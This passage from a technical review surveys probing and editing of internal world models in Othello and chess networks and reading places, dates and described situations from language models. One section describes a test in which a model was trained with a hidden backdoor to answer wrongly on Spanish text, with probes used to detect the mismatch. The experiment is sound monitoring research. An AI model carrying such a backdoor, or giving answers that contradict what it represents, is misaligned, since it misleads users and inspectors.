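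Some of the remaining 8% of moves are illegal because every edit uses the same strength. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each position and kept one that worked, about 98% of moves were legal. This is an upper bound and not a usable method, because choosing the strength requires a program that checks whether moves are legal, and anyone with that program would not need the edit. He also tried to set the strength from the probe alone, with the formula s = (A·P − t)/(V·P), where A is the activation vector, P is the probe's direction, V is the vector to subtract and t is the target probe score after the edit. The share of legal moves was one or two percentage points lower than with a fixed strength.

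The best strength for an edit also depends on how much of the game the network has processed. In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) found that the strength should fall exponentially with input length to keep a chess network's output valid. In a longer study, *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar compared edits based on linear probes with edits based on sparse autoencoders. Judged by the probability of legal moves, the linear-probe edits succeeded 88% of the time and the autoencoder edits 41%. Davis and colleagues also report that the same edits can work at different points in a game when the board is the same. A user could therefore keep a library of edits for particular pieces and squares, but might still have to adjust their strength.

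### Side effects

When Karvonen removed the pawn on c2, the probes no longer detected a pawn there, but their readings of the other pawns also became less distinct. One possible reason is that the directions for "pawn on c2" and "pawn on d2" overlap, so subtracting one weakens the reading of the other. In Othello, the directions for different squares share structure, and the same may well be true in chess.

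Li and colleagues tried to prevent such damage in Othello. Their loss normally covers only the square they want to change, so they added a term, weighted by β, that penalised changes to the other 63. This did not clearly help. In one setting, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with it, depending on β.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) propose two measures of an edit's reliability. An edit is complete if it fully changes the property it targets, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They tested both on BERT, an older language model, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb blanked out. A complete edit changes the model's representation of the subject from singular to plural, so the model should prefer "lock". If the edit is also selective, the model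 still represents "keys" as plural.

Probes trained separately from the ones used for editing measured each property, because an edit could change its own probe's output without changing much else. The reliability score, R = 2CS/(C + S), combines completeness C and selectivity S. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so it scores zero. An edit with C = 0.9 and S = 0.5 would score 0.64.

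Every method that Canby and colleagues tested gave up some completeness for selectivity or the reverse, and none was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear edits did better in early and middle layers, and linear edits did better in later ones. Replacing a property's value with another was much more reliable than trying to erase the property. According to *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023), users of gradient-based edits can choose how much selectivity to give up for completeness by adjusting the size of the change.

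The same check would be easy to run in Othello or chess, though a game board is very different from BERT's grammar. A researcher would read all 64 squares with independent probes before and after each edit and count how many changed. Legal-move scores alone are weak evidence of how many squares changed, because many boards allow the same moves.

Edits can also work without being precise. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on mixtures of ordinary Othello and games with other rules. In one variant, players delete trapped discs instead of turning them over. The probe directions for this variant and for ordinary Othello had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67, or roughly 48 degrees. Yet the directions from ordinary Othello edited the variant's board nearly as well as the variant's own directions did. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers at once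 and warn that this may push the network harder than necessary. Such a push might work in many neighbouring directions, so its success would be weak evidence of which one the network normally uses.

### Several edits at once

A user can try an ordinary legal move by adding it to the list of moves and letting the network update the board. Edits are for positions that the list cannot produce, and such positions may need many changes. Even moving one chess piece takes two changes, one to empty the old square and one to fill the new one.

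If each edit works 92% of the time and the edits are independent, ten edits would all succeed about 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). For all ten to succeed 90% of the time, each would have to work about 99% of the time.

This is only an illustration. The 92% in Karvonen's experiment is the share of legal moves after one deletion, and a network can make a legal move on a board that the edit has partly spoiled. Ten edits to the same vector also wouldn't be independent. If each one blurs the neighbouring pieces, later edits would start from a worse board, and the true figure could be lower. But researchers might find a single combined edit that works better than ten separate ones. Hazineh and colleagues changed several squares together when they swapped one move for another, with some success in the middle layers.

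### A variable that no designer specified

A chess simulator has variables for pieces, turns and castling rights, but none for the players' skill. A network that predicts real games benefits from tracking skill, since strong and weak players choose different moves. Karvonen showed that people can both read and edit the network's estimate of skill.

He averaged the 16-layer network's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 games between weak ones, then subtracted the weak average from the strong to get a skill vector. He added a small multiple of this vector at every character of the game record and had the network play 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish, a chess engine. Its win rate, counting a draw as half a win, rose only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%. When he subtracted a skill vector instead, it fell to 11.9%.

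The effect was much larger when the games began with 20 random moves. In these games, the skill vector raised the network's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%, and the 8-layer network's from 15.7% to 31.3%. Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like the work of weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. His skill probe supports this, as it classified 99.4% of 4,000 randomly opened games as low-skill. The vector apparently restored an ability the network already had.

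An emergent world model can thus offer controls that nobody would have thought to put in a simulator, but it also has more variables that a user can disturb by accident. If someone edits the board into a position that sensible players would never reach, the network might start predicting bad moves, even though it represents the position correctly. The user would then get a misleading answer about what happens next, and checking the board would not reveal why.

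### Changing the state or pushing the output

A successful edit shows that a direction in the activations can steer the output, but it does not rule out other influences. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. In those positions it must have some shortcut for finding moves that does not depend on the full board, perhaps checking whether an empty square is surrounded. Board edits still worked in this phase of the game, so the model seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. Someone who edits only the board would learn nothing about the shortcuts.

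The reverse mistake is also possible, because an edit may have no effect even though the network uses the square. Li and colleagues changed one square at a time and recorded how much the probability of a given move fell. On the network trained on random games, the maps highlighted the discs that made the move legal. But a move in Othello can trap discs along several lines, and any one line is enough to make it legal. If there are two such lines, breaking one leaves the move legal, so the map shows neither.

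Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give an example from language of how partial this kind of control can be. Researchers found a single neuron in a network trained on Amazon reviews that tracked whether the writer was pleased. Fixing the neuron at one value made the network generate positive reviews, and fixing it at another made it generate negative ones. This controlled the sentiment of the text without determining which character came next.

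When a network substitutes for a simulator, it matters whether an edit changes the state or only pushes the network towards a particular answer. The two can look identical after one move, but a further action can distinguish them, because a changed state should lead to different results for different actions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests for this difference. The researchers trained language models with about seven billion parameters to read a series of moves in an abstract puzzle and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the activations, left the written text unchanged, and looked at the next state the model predicted.

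In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit but changed the next move, the answer changed too, which a simple push towards one answer could not explain. In the 91% version, the effect also lasted when the model wrote out the states itself. It followed the edited line about 86% of the time at each of the next three states. This is close to what a simulator does when someone enters a new state. However, unlike Othello-GPT, this model had been trained to write down its state at every step.

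They then tested a common method of steering language models, which adds a vector averaged from examples of a task, such as translating from English to Spanish. The vectors changed the answers, but they were 26 times as large as the typical natural change in one model and 77 times as large in the other. They had little effect when scaled down to natural size. The vectors evidently did not recreate the activations the model normally produces at that layer when it performs the task.

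The board edits by Li, Nanda, Karvonen and their colleagues fall somewhere between these two cases. They correctly change which moves the network treats as legal, even on unreachable boards, which is hard to explain as a push towards one answer. But the researchers checked only the next move. In Othello-GPT the edit applies to the latest position in the sequence, and when another move arrives, the network can draw on all the earlier positions, where the original game is intact. A user following an edited board for ten moves would have to check after each move that the edit was still there, and perhaps make it again.

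## Reading places, dates and described situations from language models

A program can list the true state of an Othello game, but no program can do this for the situations described in the text that language models train on. So researchers have chosen facts with known answers, such as a city's latitude or the year someone died, and tried to read them from the models' activations.

### Fitting the map

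The best-known attempt is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They used Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and collected six sets of names with known coordinates or dates. The largest set had 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings. The others covered the United States, New York City, historical figures, artworks (songs, films and books) and New York Times headlines.

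They ran each name through the model and fitted probes to the residual stream at the name's last token, much as one would for a board. Because coordinates and dates are numbers, each probe was a linear regression, with weights W that minimise ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖². Each row of A holds the activations for one name, and the matching row of Y holds its true coordinates or date. The second term keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples.

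They scored the probes with R², which is one minus the ratio of the squared errors to the squared errors of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Names | Number | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
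| United States places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Artworks (release date) | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Nonlinear probes scored at most 0.015 higher than linear ones and did worse on three of the six sets, so the linear probes missed little. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It also rose with model size. The 7-billion-parameter model scored only 0.219 on New York City, but Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that large enough models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

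Predictions with an R² of about 0.9 can still have large errors. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model and got almost the same scores. On the places for which he also had data for a later comparison, R² was 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude, but the median error was 758 km. For the year of death, the median error was 95 years.

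The reading also depends on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the place, whereas a city's position in a simulator would not. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name noticeably lowered the accuracy, and so did writing the name in capitals.

### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a serious objection to their own result. Suppose the model stores only which country each place belongs to. Its activations then contain one direction for each country, all at right angles to each other, so France is no nearer to Spain than to Japan.

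A probe can still produce a good map from activations that encode only a place's country. Suppose the activation vector x for every place in country k is the basis vector eₖ. Trained on true latitudes, the probe can learn the weights w = 46·e(France) + 36·e(Japan) − 10·e(Brazil) + …. For any French town, w·x is then 46, roughly the latitude of the middle of France. A second set of weights does the same for longitude. The probe places every town in the middle of its country, so the plot looks like a world map, even though the probe learned all the geometry from the labels.

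Such a map would score higher than the real one. Barenholtz calculated the score for a predictor that is given only the true country of each place and outputs the average position of that country's places in the training data. It reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so a score of 0.91 can't rule out the objection.

A better test is to leave a whole country out of the probe's training. If countries are unrelated directions, a probe trained without French places has no useful weight for the direction "France" and should be unable to locate Marseille. Gurnee and Tegmark trained a new probe for each country they left out, and did the same with American states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. They measured the effect with the proximity error, the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to a place's true position than that place's own predicted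 position is. Random predictions would score 0.5.

| Names | What they left out | Error when the probe had seen the group | Error when it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | a country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States places | a state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | a borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | a century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Artworks | a decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
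| Headlines | a year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error more than doubles for countries but stays far below chance. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions, the missing countries were in roughly the right direction from the others but not in the right place. They take this as weak evidence that the model has its own geometry and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude.

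The evidence is weak because a slightly richer list of features would give the same result. French places might share a "western Europe" direction with Spanish and German ones, and the probe would already have learned from those where western Europe is. Gurnee and Tegmark concede that they cannot rule out a hierarchy of such features.

Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving out whole continents, so the probe had no neighbouring countries to go by. Every set of activations and word vectors he tried then scored below zero. With the Americas left out, the probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 misplaced the typical American location by 152 degrees of longitude. One would expect this from a hierarchy of regions. It doesn't prove that there is no map, because a model could store positions on something like a curved surface, and a linear probe fitted to one side might fail on the other.

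He also removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country. R² fell to 0.01 or less, but a probe fitted to the remainder still put places within a country in partly the right order, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Llama-2 therefore represents more about a place's location than its country. This extra detail has very little effect on R² because almost all the variation in the data lies between countries.

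Someone planning a journey would need that detail. The New York results are the most discouraging in the table on this point, because an error of 0.433 for an unseen borough is not much better than guessing. A network with suitable training can contain a street-level map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a network in which a linear probe finds the coordinates of unseen Manhattan intersections with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for a random network. The paper states that it does not show the network using those coordinates.

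Date predictions are less affected when a group is left out. Leaving out a century hardly changes the error for historical figures, so the model must place neighbouring centuries near each other. But Barenholtz found almost no order within a century, with a correlation of 0.12 at best. Knowing only the century of each death already gives an R² of 1.00 to two decimal places, so a model can score well on this test without encoding which of two contemporaries died first.

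### How much of the map is in the words

Places in the same region tend to appear in text with the same languages, currencies and kinds of weather. A model that has learned only which words appear together might therefore give neighbouring places similar activations without having learned what we would call a map.

Barenholtz replaced the language model with static word vectors. Each word gets one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. A name gets the average of its words' vectors, so no network processes it. These vectors predicted coordinates with an R² between 0.50 and 0.59, and years of death with an R² between 0.42 and 0.57.

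Some clues to a place's location are easy to recognise. The names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western places are closer to the names of American universities and southern places are closer to "dengue". Together, these associations are enough to put a place in approximately the right part of the world without any explicit coordinates.

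Averaging has an obvious weakness, since it cannot tell apart two people with the same name. Barenholtz therefore tried vectors that belong to Wikipedia articles instead of words, so that each one stands for a single identified place or person. On the items that had such a vector, the results were:

| Source of the reading | R², latitude | R², longitude | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
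| One vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The article vectors predict years of death as well as the language model does, within the margin of error. The model is clearly better at places, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km. The comparison favors the article vectors because Barenholtz selects the vector for the right Paris, whereas the model has to infer which one is meant. The vectors were also fitted to Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed word associations can produce most of the score, but does not claim that the model works the same way.

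Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes putting such comparisons on a common scale by scoring each probe as U = (R² − floor)/(ceiling − floor). The floor is the R² that simple inputs already achieve, and the ceiling is the R² that the full input could achieve. Assuming a ceiling of 1 for latitude, Llama-2's 0.89 covers 79% of the available range if the averaged word vectors set the floor, and 48% if the article vectors do. For years of death, the two figures are 61% and 10%. The same R² can therefore represent a large or small gain, depending on which inputs set the floor. Garg applied a floor computed from the input text to four well-known probing studies and found that the text largely explained some of their claims but not others.

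Where a model's answer comes from hardly matters to someone who only wants to look up Lyon's location, but it does matter when the facts depart from the usual associations. For example, a simulator has to put the town of Paris, Texas, in Texas, even though it shares its name with the French city. Barenholtz recommends testing models on cases like this, where the true place or date differs from what the words suggest.

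His largest model dates from 2023, and later models may do better, but they don't automatically organise places well. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models from the GPT, Qwen and Gemma families to describe locations, and compared several ways of representing the location. With the simplest representation, clusters in the activations for Los Angeles were scattered across the city almost at random. When the researchers gave the location as a continuous encoding, the clusters formed coherent districts.

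### Whether the model uses its map

A readable map is useful for checking a model's plans only if the model uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons (units in the feed-forward layers) whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found several whose activity follows latitude, longitude or date across different kinds of names, although nobody had trained them to do this.

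They then controlled one such neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model. Its activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. The prompt named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They held the neuron at a fixed value throughout the prompt and tried a range of values. For a song, a film and a book, changing this value alone changed the decade the model predicted.

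This shows that the neuron affects answers about dates, at least for three famous works. The experiment measured only one token, so the result could come from a changed state or from a push towards one answer. A changed state would also affect answers to other questions, such as whether the author could have used a computer.

Switching neurons off gave more mixed results. Setting one space neuron to zero made the model much worse at predicting the word "Europe" after "one of the tallest active volcanoes in", in a sentence about Mount Etna. The loss rose by 1.97, which means the probability of the right word fell to about a seventh of what it had been. When the researchers switched off the time neuron from the decade experiment, most of the largest losses were on the titles of songs and albums and only a few were on dates, so this neuron does more than track time.

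*More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether spatial representations as a whole affect what language models do, using DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, both much smaller than Llama-2-70B. Intervening on these representations changed the models' next-word predictions and their performance on a task that requires geographic information. These results answer the objection that the map is a mere correlation, but they fall far short of showing that one could move a city in the activations and get correct travel times to its new neighbours.

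Gurnee and Tegmark write that the representations they found "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right". They call them ingredients of one, and say that they conjecture, but do not show, that a fuller causal model lies behind them. On Andreas's scale from lookup table to simulator, these representations are a map, which has no update rule.

### Time axes and date arithmetic

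Dates offer a simple way to look for something like an update. If years lie in order along a line in the activations, a model might add seven years by moving along it. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that represent time along a straighter line answer more questions about time correctly. They wrote 15,000 questions in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, covering date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. The open models they tested include several from 2025, such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS.

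For each model and language, the study measured how well a linear probe could read years, months and days from the activations, and compared this "linearity" with the model's average accuracy on the three tasks. The correlation across models was 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese, but only 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and 0.10 in Hausa.

In Hausa, the way the tokeniser splits dates seems to be a different and earlier problem. It breaks the month "Oktoba" into "O", "kt" and "oba". In date arithmetic, accuracy was lower where there was more of this kind of splitting, with a correlation of −0.97. A model that cannot put the date together from its pieces presumably gets little help from a well-ordered axis.

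Accuracy was most closely linked to how linearly the models represented years. The links for months and days were weaker and varied between languages, and Bhatia and colleagues infer that models form less robust representations of them. The links may also be weaker because calendar arithmetic needs a rule for carrying over into the next month, which a linear axis doesn't supply. Thirty days after 20 January is 19 February, but moving thirty steps from 20 along a line of days gives 50.

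Bhatia and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Better-trained models could have both straighter axes and higher accuracy without one causing the other. Some of the accuracy figures also look odd. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters averaged 59.2%, while GPT-OSS with 20 billion averaged 20.0%. The models had to answer directly, without worked examples, which probably understates what some of them can do. An experiment that moved a date along the axis and checked the resulting sum would be much more informative.

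### From stored facts to described situations

The facts discussed so far are ones the model learned during training. Lyon's position, for example, is stored in the weights, and the model retrieves it when it reads the name. But a simulator mostly deals with facts that are true only in the situation at hand. If a prompt reads "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the model can't have learned where this Alice lives during training. It has to build a representation of the situation from the text, as Othello-GPT builds one of the board from a list of moves.

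Researchers have looked for such states since at least 2021. That year, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* tested two older models, BART and T5, on short texts about beakers of coloured liquid or objects in rooms. It applied a probe to the tokens that first mentioned a beaker to find out what that beaker held at the end of the text.

A probe for each possible situation would be hopeless, because the number of situations grows with every person and object. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, get round this by reading the pieces separately and then joining them. Their model was Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama-2 trained to follow instructions. For the text about Alice and Bob, the method works like this:

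1. Read the words. One linear probe looks for names, another for countries, and others for occupations and foods. At each token, a probe returns a value such as "Laos", or nothing if no value scores above a threshold.

2. Find out which words belong together. Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt had shown that the activations for a word are roughly a sum, Z = f + b, where f carries the word's meaning and b marks what it is bound to. "Alice" and "Laos" have matching values of b, and so do "Bob" and "Peru".

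3. Join them. For each country, occupation and food, choose the name whose binding part is most similar. The output is a list of propositions, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

The second step requires knowing which directions in the activations carry b. Feng and colleagues first erased the binding by moving the two people's binding vectors to their midpoint, so the model could only guess who lived where. They then measured the probability F(x, y) of a correct answer when Alice is pushed in a direction x and Laos in a direction y, with opposite pushes for Bob and Peru. This probability should rise above one half only when the two pushes match, so the matrix of second derivatives, H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF, shows which directions go together. Its 50 strongest dimensions, out of 5,120, were enough.

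They confirmed this by swapping these 50 dimensions between two people. The model then swapped the two people's countries in its answers, while the names stayed the same. The swap also worked in texts about three people, although the researchers had derived the directions from texts about two. So the binding directions pass the same kind of test as the board directions in Othello-GPT.

### When the reading is better than the answer

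In the main test, each text gave six facts: the country, occupation and favourite food of each of two people. Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on template sentences, then tested them on short stories that another language model had written from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they also asked Tulu directly about each fact.

In three further tests, the researchers put the instruction "Always answer the opposite." before the text. In a final test, they trained the model to give wrong answers whenever the text was in Spanish, imitating a backdoor that an attacker might hide in a model. The overlap in the table is the number of facts that appear in both the output and the truth, divided by the number that appear in either.

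| Text | All six facts right, asking | All six facts right, probes | Overlap, asking | Overlap, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, "opposite" | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, "opposite" | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, "opposite" | 6% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
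| Spanish stories, backdoor | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

When nothing interferes with the model, asking it works at least as well as probing it, and much better for stories. The probes are useful in the other rows. The instruction to answer the opposite ruins the answers but barely changes the probe readings. With the backdoor, every answer is wrong, but the probes still recover most of the facts. Apparently the model forms a fairly accurate representation of the text and then gives answers that contradict it.

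The "opposite" result is perhaps less impressive than it looks, since a model must represent the right answer to follow the instruction and avoid it. The backdoor is closer to what an inspector would worry about. In that test the probes got all six facts right only 9% of the time, so they could signal that the model's answers might be wrong but could not provide a reliable description in their place.

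A third case concerned gender bias. The texts stated the gender of two people with stereotypically male or female occupations, and sometimes contradicted the stereotype. Both the model's answers and the probe's readings were more accurate when the text agreed with the stereotype, though the gap was significantly smaller for the readings. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias enters both when the model represents the situation and when it answers. A probe can avoid the bias added at the answering stage, but its readings will still reflect any bias in the representation.

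Most of the errors in stories are failures to recognise the right words. The probes found the right names in 99% of stories, countries in 92%, occupations in 88% and foods in 85%. If these errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68% of stories, even before counting binding errors, in which a word is assigned to the wrong person. Binding is still essential. When the researchers replaced the binding directions with random ones, the overlap for templates fell to 0.33, the same score as recognising every word but assigning half of them to the wrong person.

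The world in these experiments contains only two people, and each domain has between 14 and 60 possible values. With three people, the similarity measure no longer clearly separated the second from the third, though the exchanges still worked. Tulu-2-13b is also old and fairly small by now. Both this method and Gurnee and Tegmark's require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers have only for models with published weights. As a result, none of the experiments here was done on a leading commercial model of 2026.

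### Situations with space and change

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers found a three-dimensional subspace of the model's activations that seemed to hold the positions of objects described in a text. They pushed the activations along one of its directions, such as "above", and checked whether the model's answer about the objects changed to match. For "above", it did in all 100 cases.

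Results are less consistent on longer spatial tasks. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) studies prompts that require a model to work out relations between positions or follow a series of spatial instructions. Linear probes reached an R² of 0.37 to 0.40 at best. Copying activations from one run into another shifted the answers towards the first run's path, so the model was using the information. But the representations faded within a task and differed between tasks, so a user would have to find the state again for every new kind of question.

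Nothing changes in the texts about Alice and Bob, but an inspector will often want to know what is true after several changes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which people put objects into boxes and take them out again. The researchers looked for the contents of all the boxes in Llama-3.1-70B's residual stream at the last token, where Othello-GPT holds its board, and did not find them. Probe scores need careful interpretation here too, because with seven boxes, a given object is absent from six, so a probe that always answers "not present" is right about 86% of the time.

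This result makes it harder to read out the whole current state. The model may well answer a question about one box correctly by going back to the sentences that mention it. In that case, no single point in its activations contains a complete, up-to-date list of contents, and editing the situation requires finding and changing each place from which the model would collect its answer.

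## Finding the rule by which the network updates its board

A readable, editable board provides the state s, but a simulator also needs the update rule T. Othello-GPT represents the board almost perfectly after most moves, so something in the network must compute how moves change the board. But the network may not contain T in a form that anyone could copy out and run.

### Sixty moves and eight layers

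An ordinary Othello program keeps one board and changes it after every move, so it computes the board after move 20 from the board after move 19. Othello-GPT can't work like this, because each layer can read only what lower layers have written at the current move and earlier ones. If the network finishes the board for move 19 in its sixth layer, the seventh layer is the first that can use it to compute the board for move 20, and the eighth and last layer is the first that can use that result for move 21. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take 60 layers, one for each move of the longest game.

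The network therefore has to work out the board again at every move, from the whole list. It can reuse work from earlier moves only if that work is unfinished. A reader makes this argument in the discussion under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. To know which discs a move turns over, the network has to know who owned them, and that depends on earlier captures. A component that computed every capture exactly would need its own earlier answers as input. (Language models can avoid this problem by writing down the state after each step and reading it back, as the puzzle-solving models of Shih and colleagues did.)

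The network relies heavily on unfinished work from earlier positions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose training does not reward work at one position for helping at later ones. The myopic network trained less stably and never performed as well, and probes showed that it represented the board much more weakly. Both networks had six layers and were smaller than Othello-GPT.

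### From a list of moves to a board

A square is occupied once its token has appeared in the list, so the occupied squares are easy to find. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note that accompanies the forum post, the token for the latest move marks its own square directly, and some attention heads in the first layer bring in the squares from earlier moves.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this from the network's weights. An attention head reads the vector m for a token and writes mVO, where V and O are two of the head's weight tables. If the output means "someone has played here", it should point away from the probes' direction for "empty". The cosine similarity between the two averaged −0.862 over the 60 squares, where −1 means exactly opposite. A probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones 76.8% of the time before the first attention step and 98.9% of the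 time immediately after it.

Working out who owns each disc is harder. The network labels discs "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, so the labels swap every turn. A disc that Black captures from White is therefore "yours" both before and after the move, and the update rule is to swap the label of every disc except the captured ones.

This helps explain why some heads attend only to one player's moves. A head that looks back an even number of moves can copy the labels unchanged, because the same player is about to move in both positions, but one that looks back an odd number has to reverse them. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a forum post based on a bachelor's thesis, Maar (2025) found that most heads are of one kind or the other. Their attention hardly varies from game to game, and they usually give less weight to moves further back.

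Maar proposes that these heads copy each disc's owner from earlier positions, giving more weight to positions where a move had just flipped the disc. Each layer would then take roughly a weighted average of the previous layer's estimates for a square over the last ten moves or so. In one game, the network's second layer started with the wrong owner for D3 at move 19. Its attention step corrected this, apparently because the first layer had already recorded that D3 changed owner at move 16. Such an average can partly replace step-by-step updating without first needing a finished board.

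To test the idea, Maar kept only the parts of the activations that the idea relies on and computed what the attention layers would output from those alone. The result matched the real attention output on who owned the disc for 82% of discs, and for up to 97% at some combinations of layer, move and square. With only the record of which discs had just flipped, the match was 77%. Maar calls the account a rough approximation of something more complicated.

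The feed-forward part of each layer then has to apply the latest capture. The network's record of newly flipped discs, which people can read and edit, becomes more accurate over the layers, with its F1 score rising from 74.8 after the first layer to 94.8 after the fourth. In Maar's example, the move at 19 captured D3 again, and a single neuron in the second layer contributed much of the signal marking it as flipped. Judging by its weights, this neuron responds when someone plays on H7, G6 or F5 and captures along the diagonal as far as C2.

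The network could do all this and still get the board wrong. To test whether the probe's reading changes correctly with the move, Cao and colleagues took 1,000 positions and compared two legal moves in each. One move flipped a single disc, and the other had no effect on any line through that disc. The probe's score for the disc's owner differed by an average of 14 logits between the two moves. A difference of three logits already changes the odds about twentyfold, so the network clearly makes this simplest kind of update.

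The activations also contain information about broken rules. Othello-GPT has to process any move it receives, whereas a simulator can reject illegal ones. Cao and colleagues replaced a move with an illegal one and fitted linear probes to the activations at that point. The probes distinguished legal from illegal moves 89% of the time. Probes that also identified which of three rules the move broke were right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did worst on moves to occupied squares, with an F1 score of 0.64.

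### Legal moves before a correct board

In the second half of the game, from about move 30, the network often finds the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the correct board appears. This suggests that it does not always work out the board before the moves. Nanda and colleagues applied the network's final conversion step after each layer, as if the network ended there, and noted the first layer at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves. They compared this with the first layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly. The moves came first increasingly often as the game went on.

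Requiring a perfect board may be too strict, since one irrelevant error would make the board count as late. The researchers therefore tried requiring only 90% of the squares to be correct, and then only the discs needed to make each legal move possible. The pattern remained under both, which fits the idea that late in the game the network finds moves partly through shortcuts and partly through the board.

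Maar found another sign that the computation has no single path. The last feed-forward step normally receives everything the earlier layers have written at the current move, but Maar gave it only the output of the first layer and of the last attention step. The network then ranked an illegal move first in only 0.061% of positions, up from 0.007%. Most of what the middle layers write therefore affects the final step only through the last attention step.

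Cao and colleagues report that the probability of illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58, but this is weak evidence that the shortcuts cause errors. They present the figure as the risk at a single move, while their appendix describes a running total over the game. A running total fits better with the 115 games out of 1,000 that contained an illegal move, and it would rise even if late moves were no riskier than early ones.

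### The case for a bag of heuristics

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that Othello-GPT computes the board by combining many independent rules rather than by running a single algorithm. Each rule covers a small part of the board and is right most of the time. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics, but say they cannot rule out that the network also has a compact algorithm.

Their strongest evidence concerns legal moves. There are 1,036 possible patterns, one for every combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs (one to six) that fits on the board. Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that are active when one of the patterns for a particular move is present. In the fifth to seventh layers, such neurons covered 75.2% of all patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. When the researchers accepted scores above 0.9 and included neurons that respond to patterns for several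 moves, coverage rose to 90.6%.

Each neuron also has a small effect on the output. Switching off a pattern neuron in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5% and changed the probabilities of other moves by 0.03%. In the last layer, switching off a neuron instead raised the matching move's probability by 15%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the last-layer neurons even out the probabilities, since all legal moves are equally likely in the training games.

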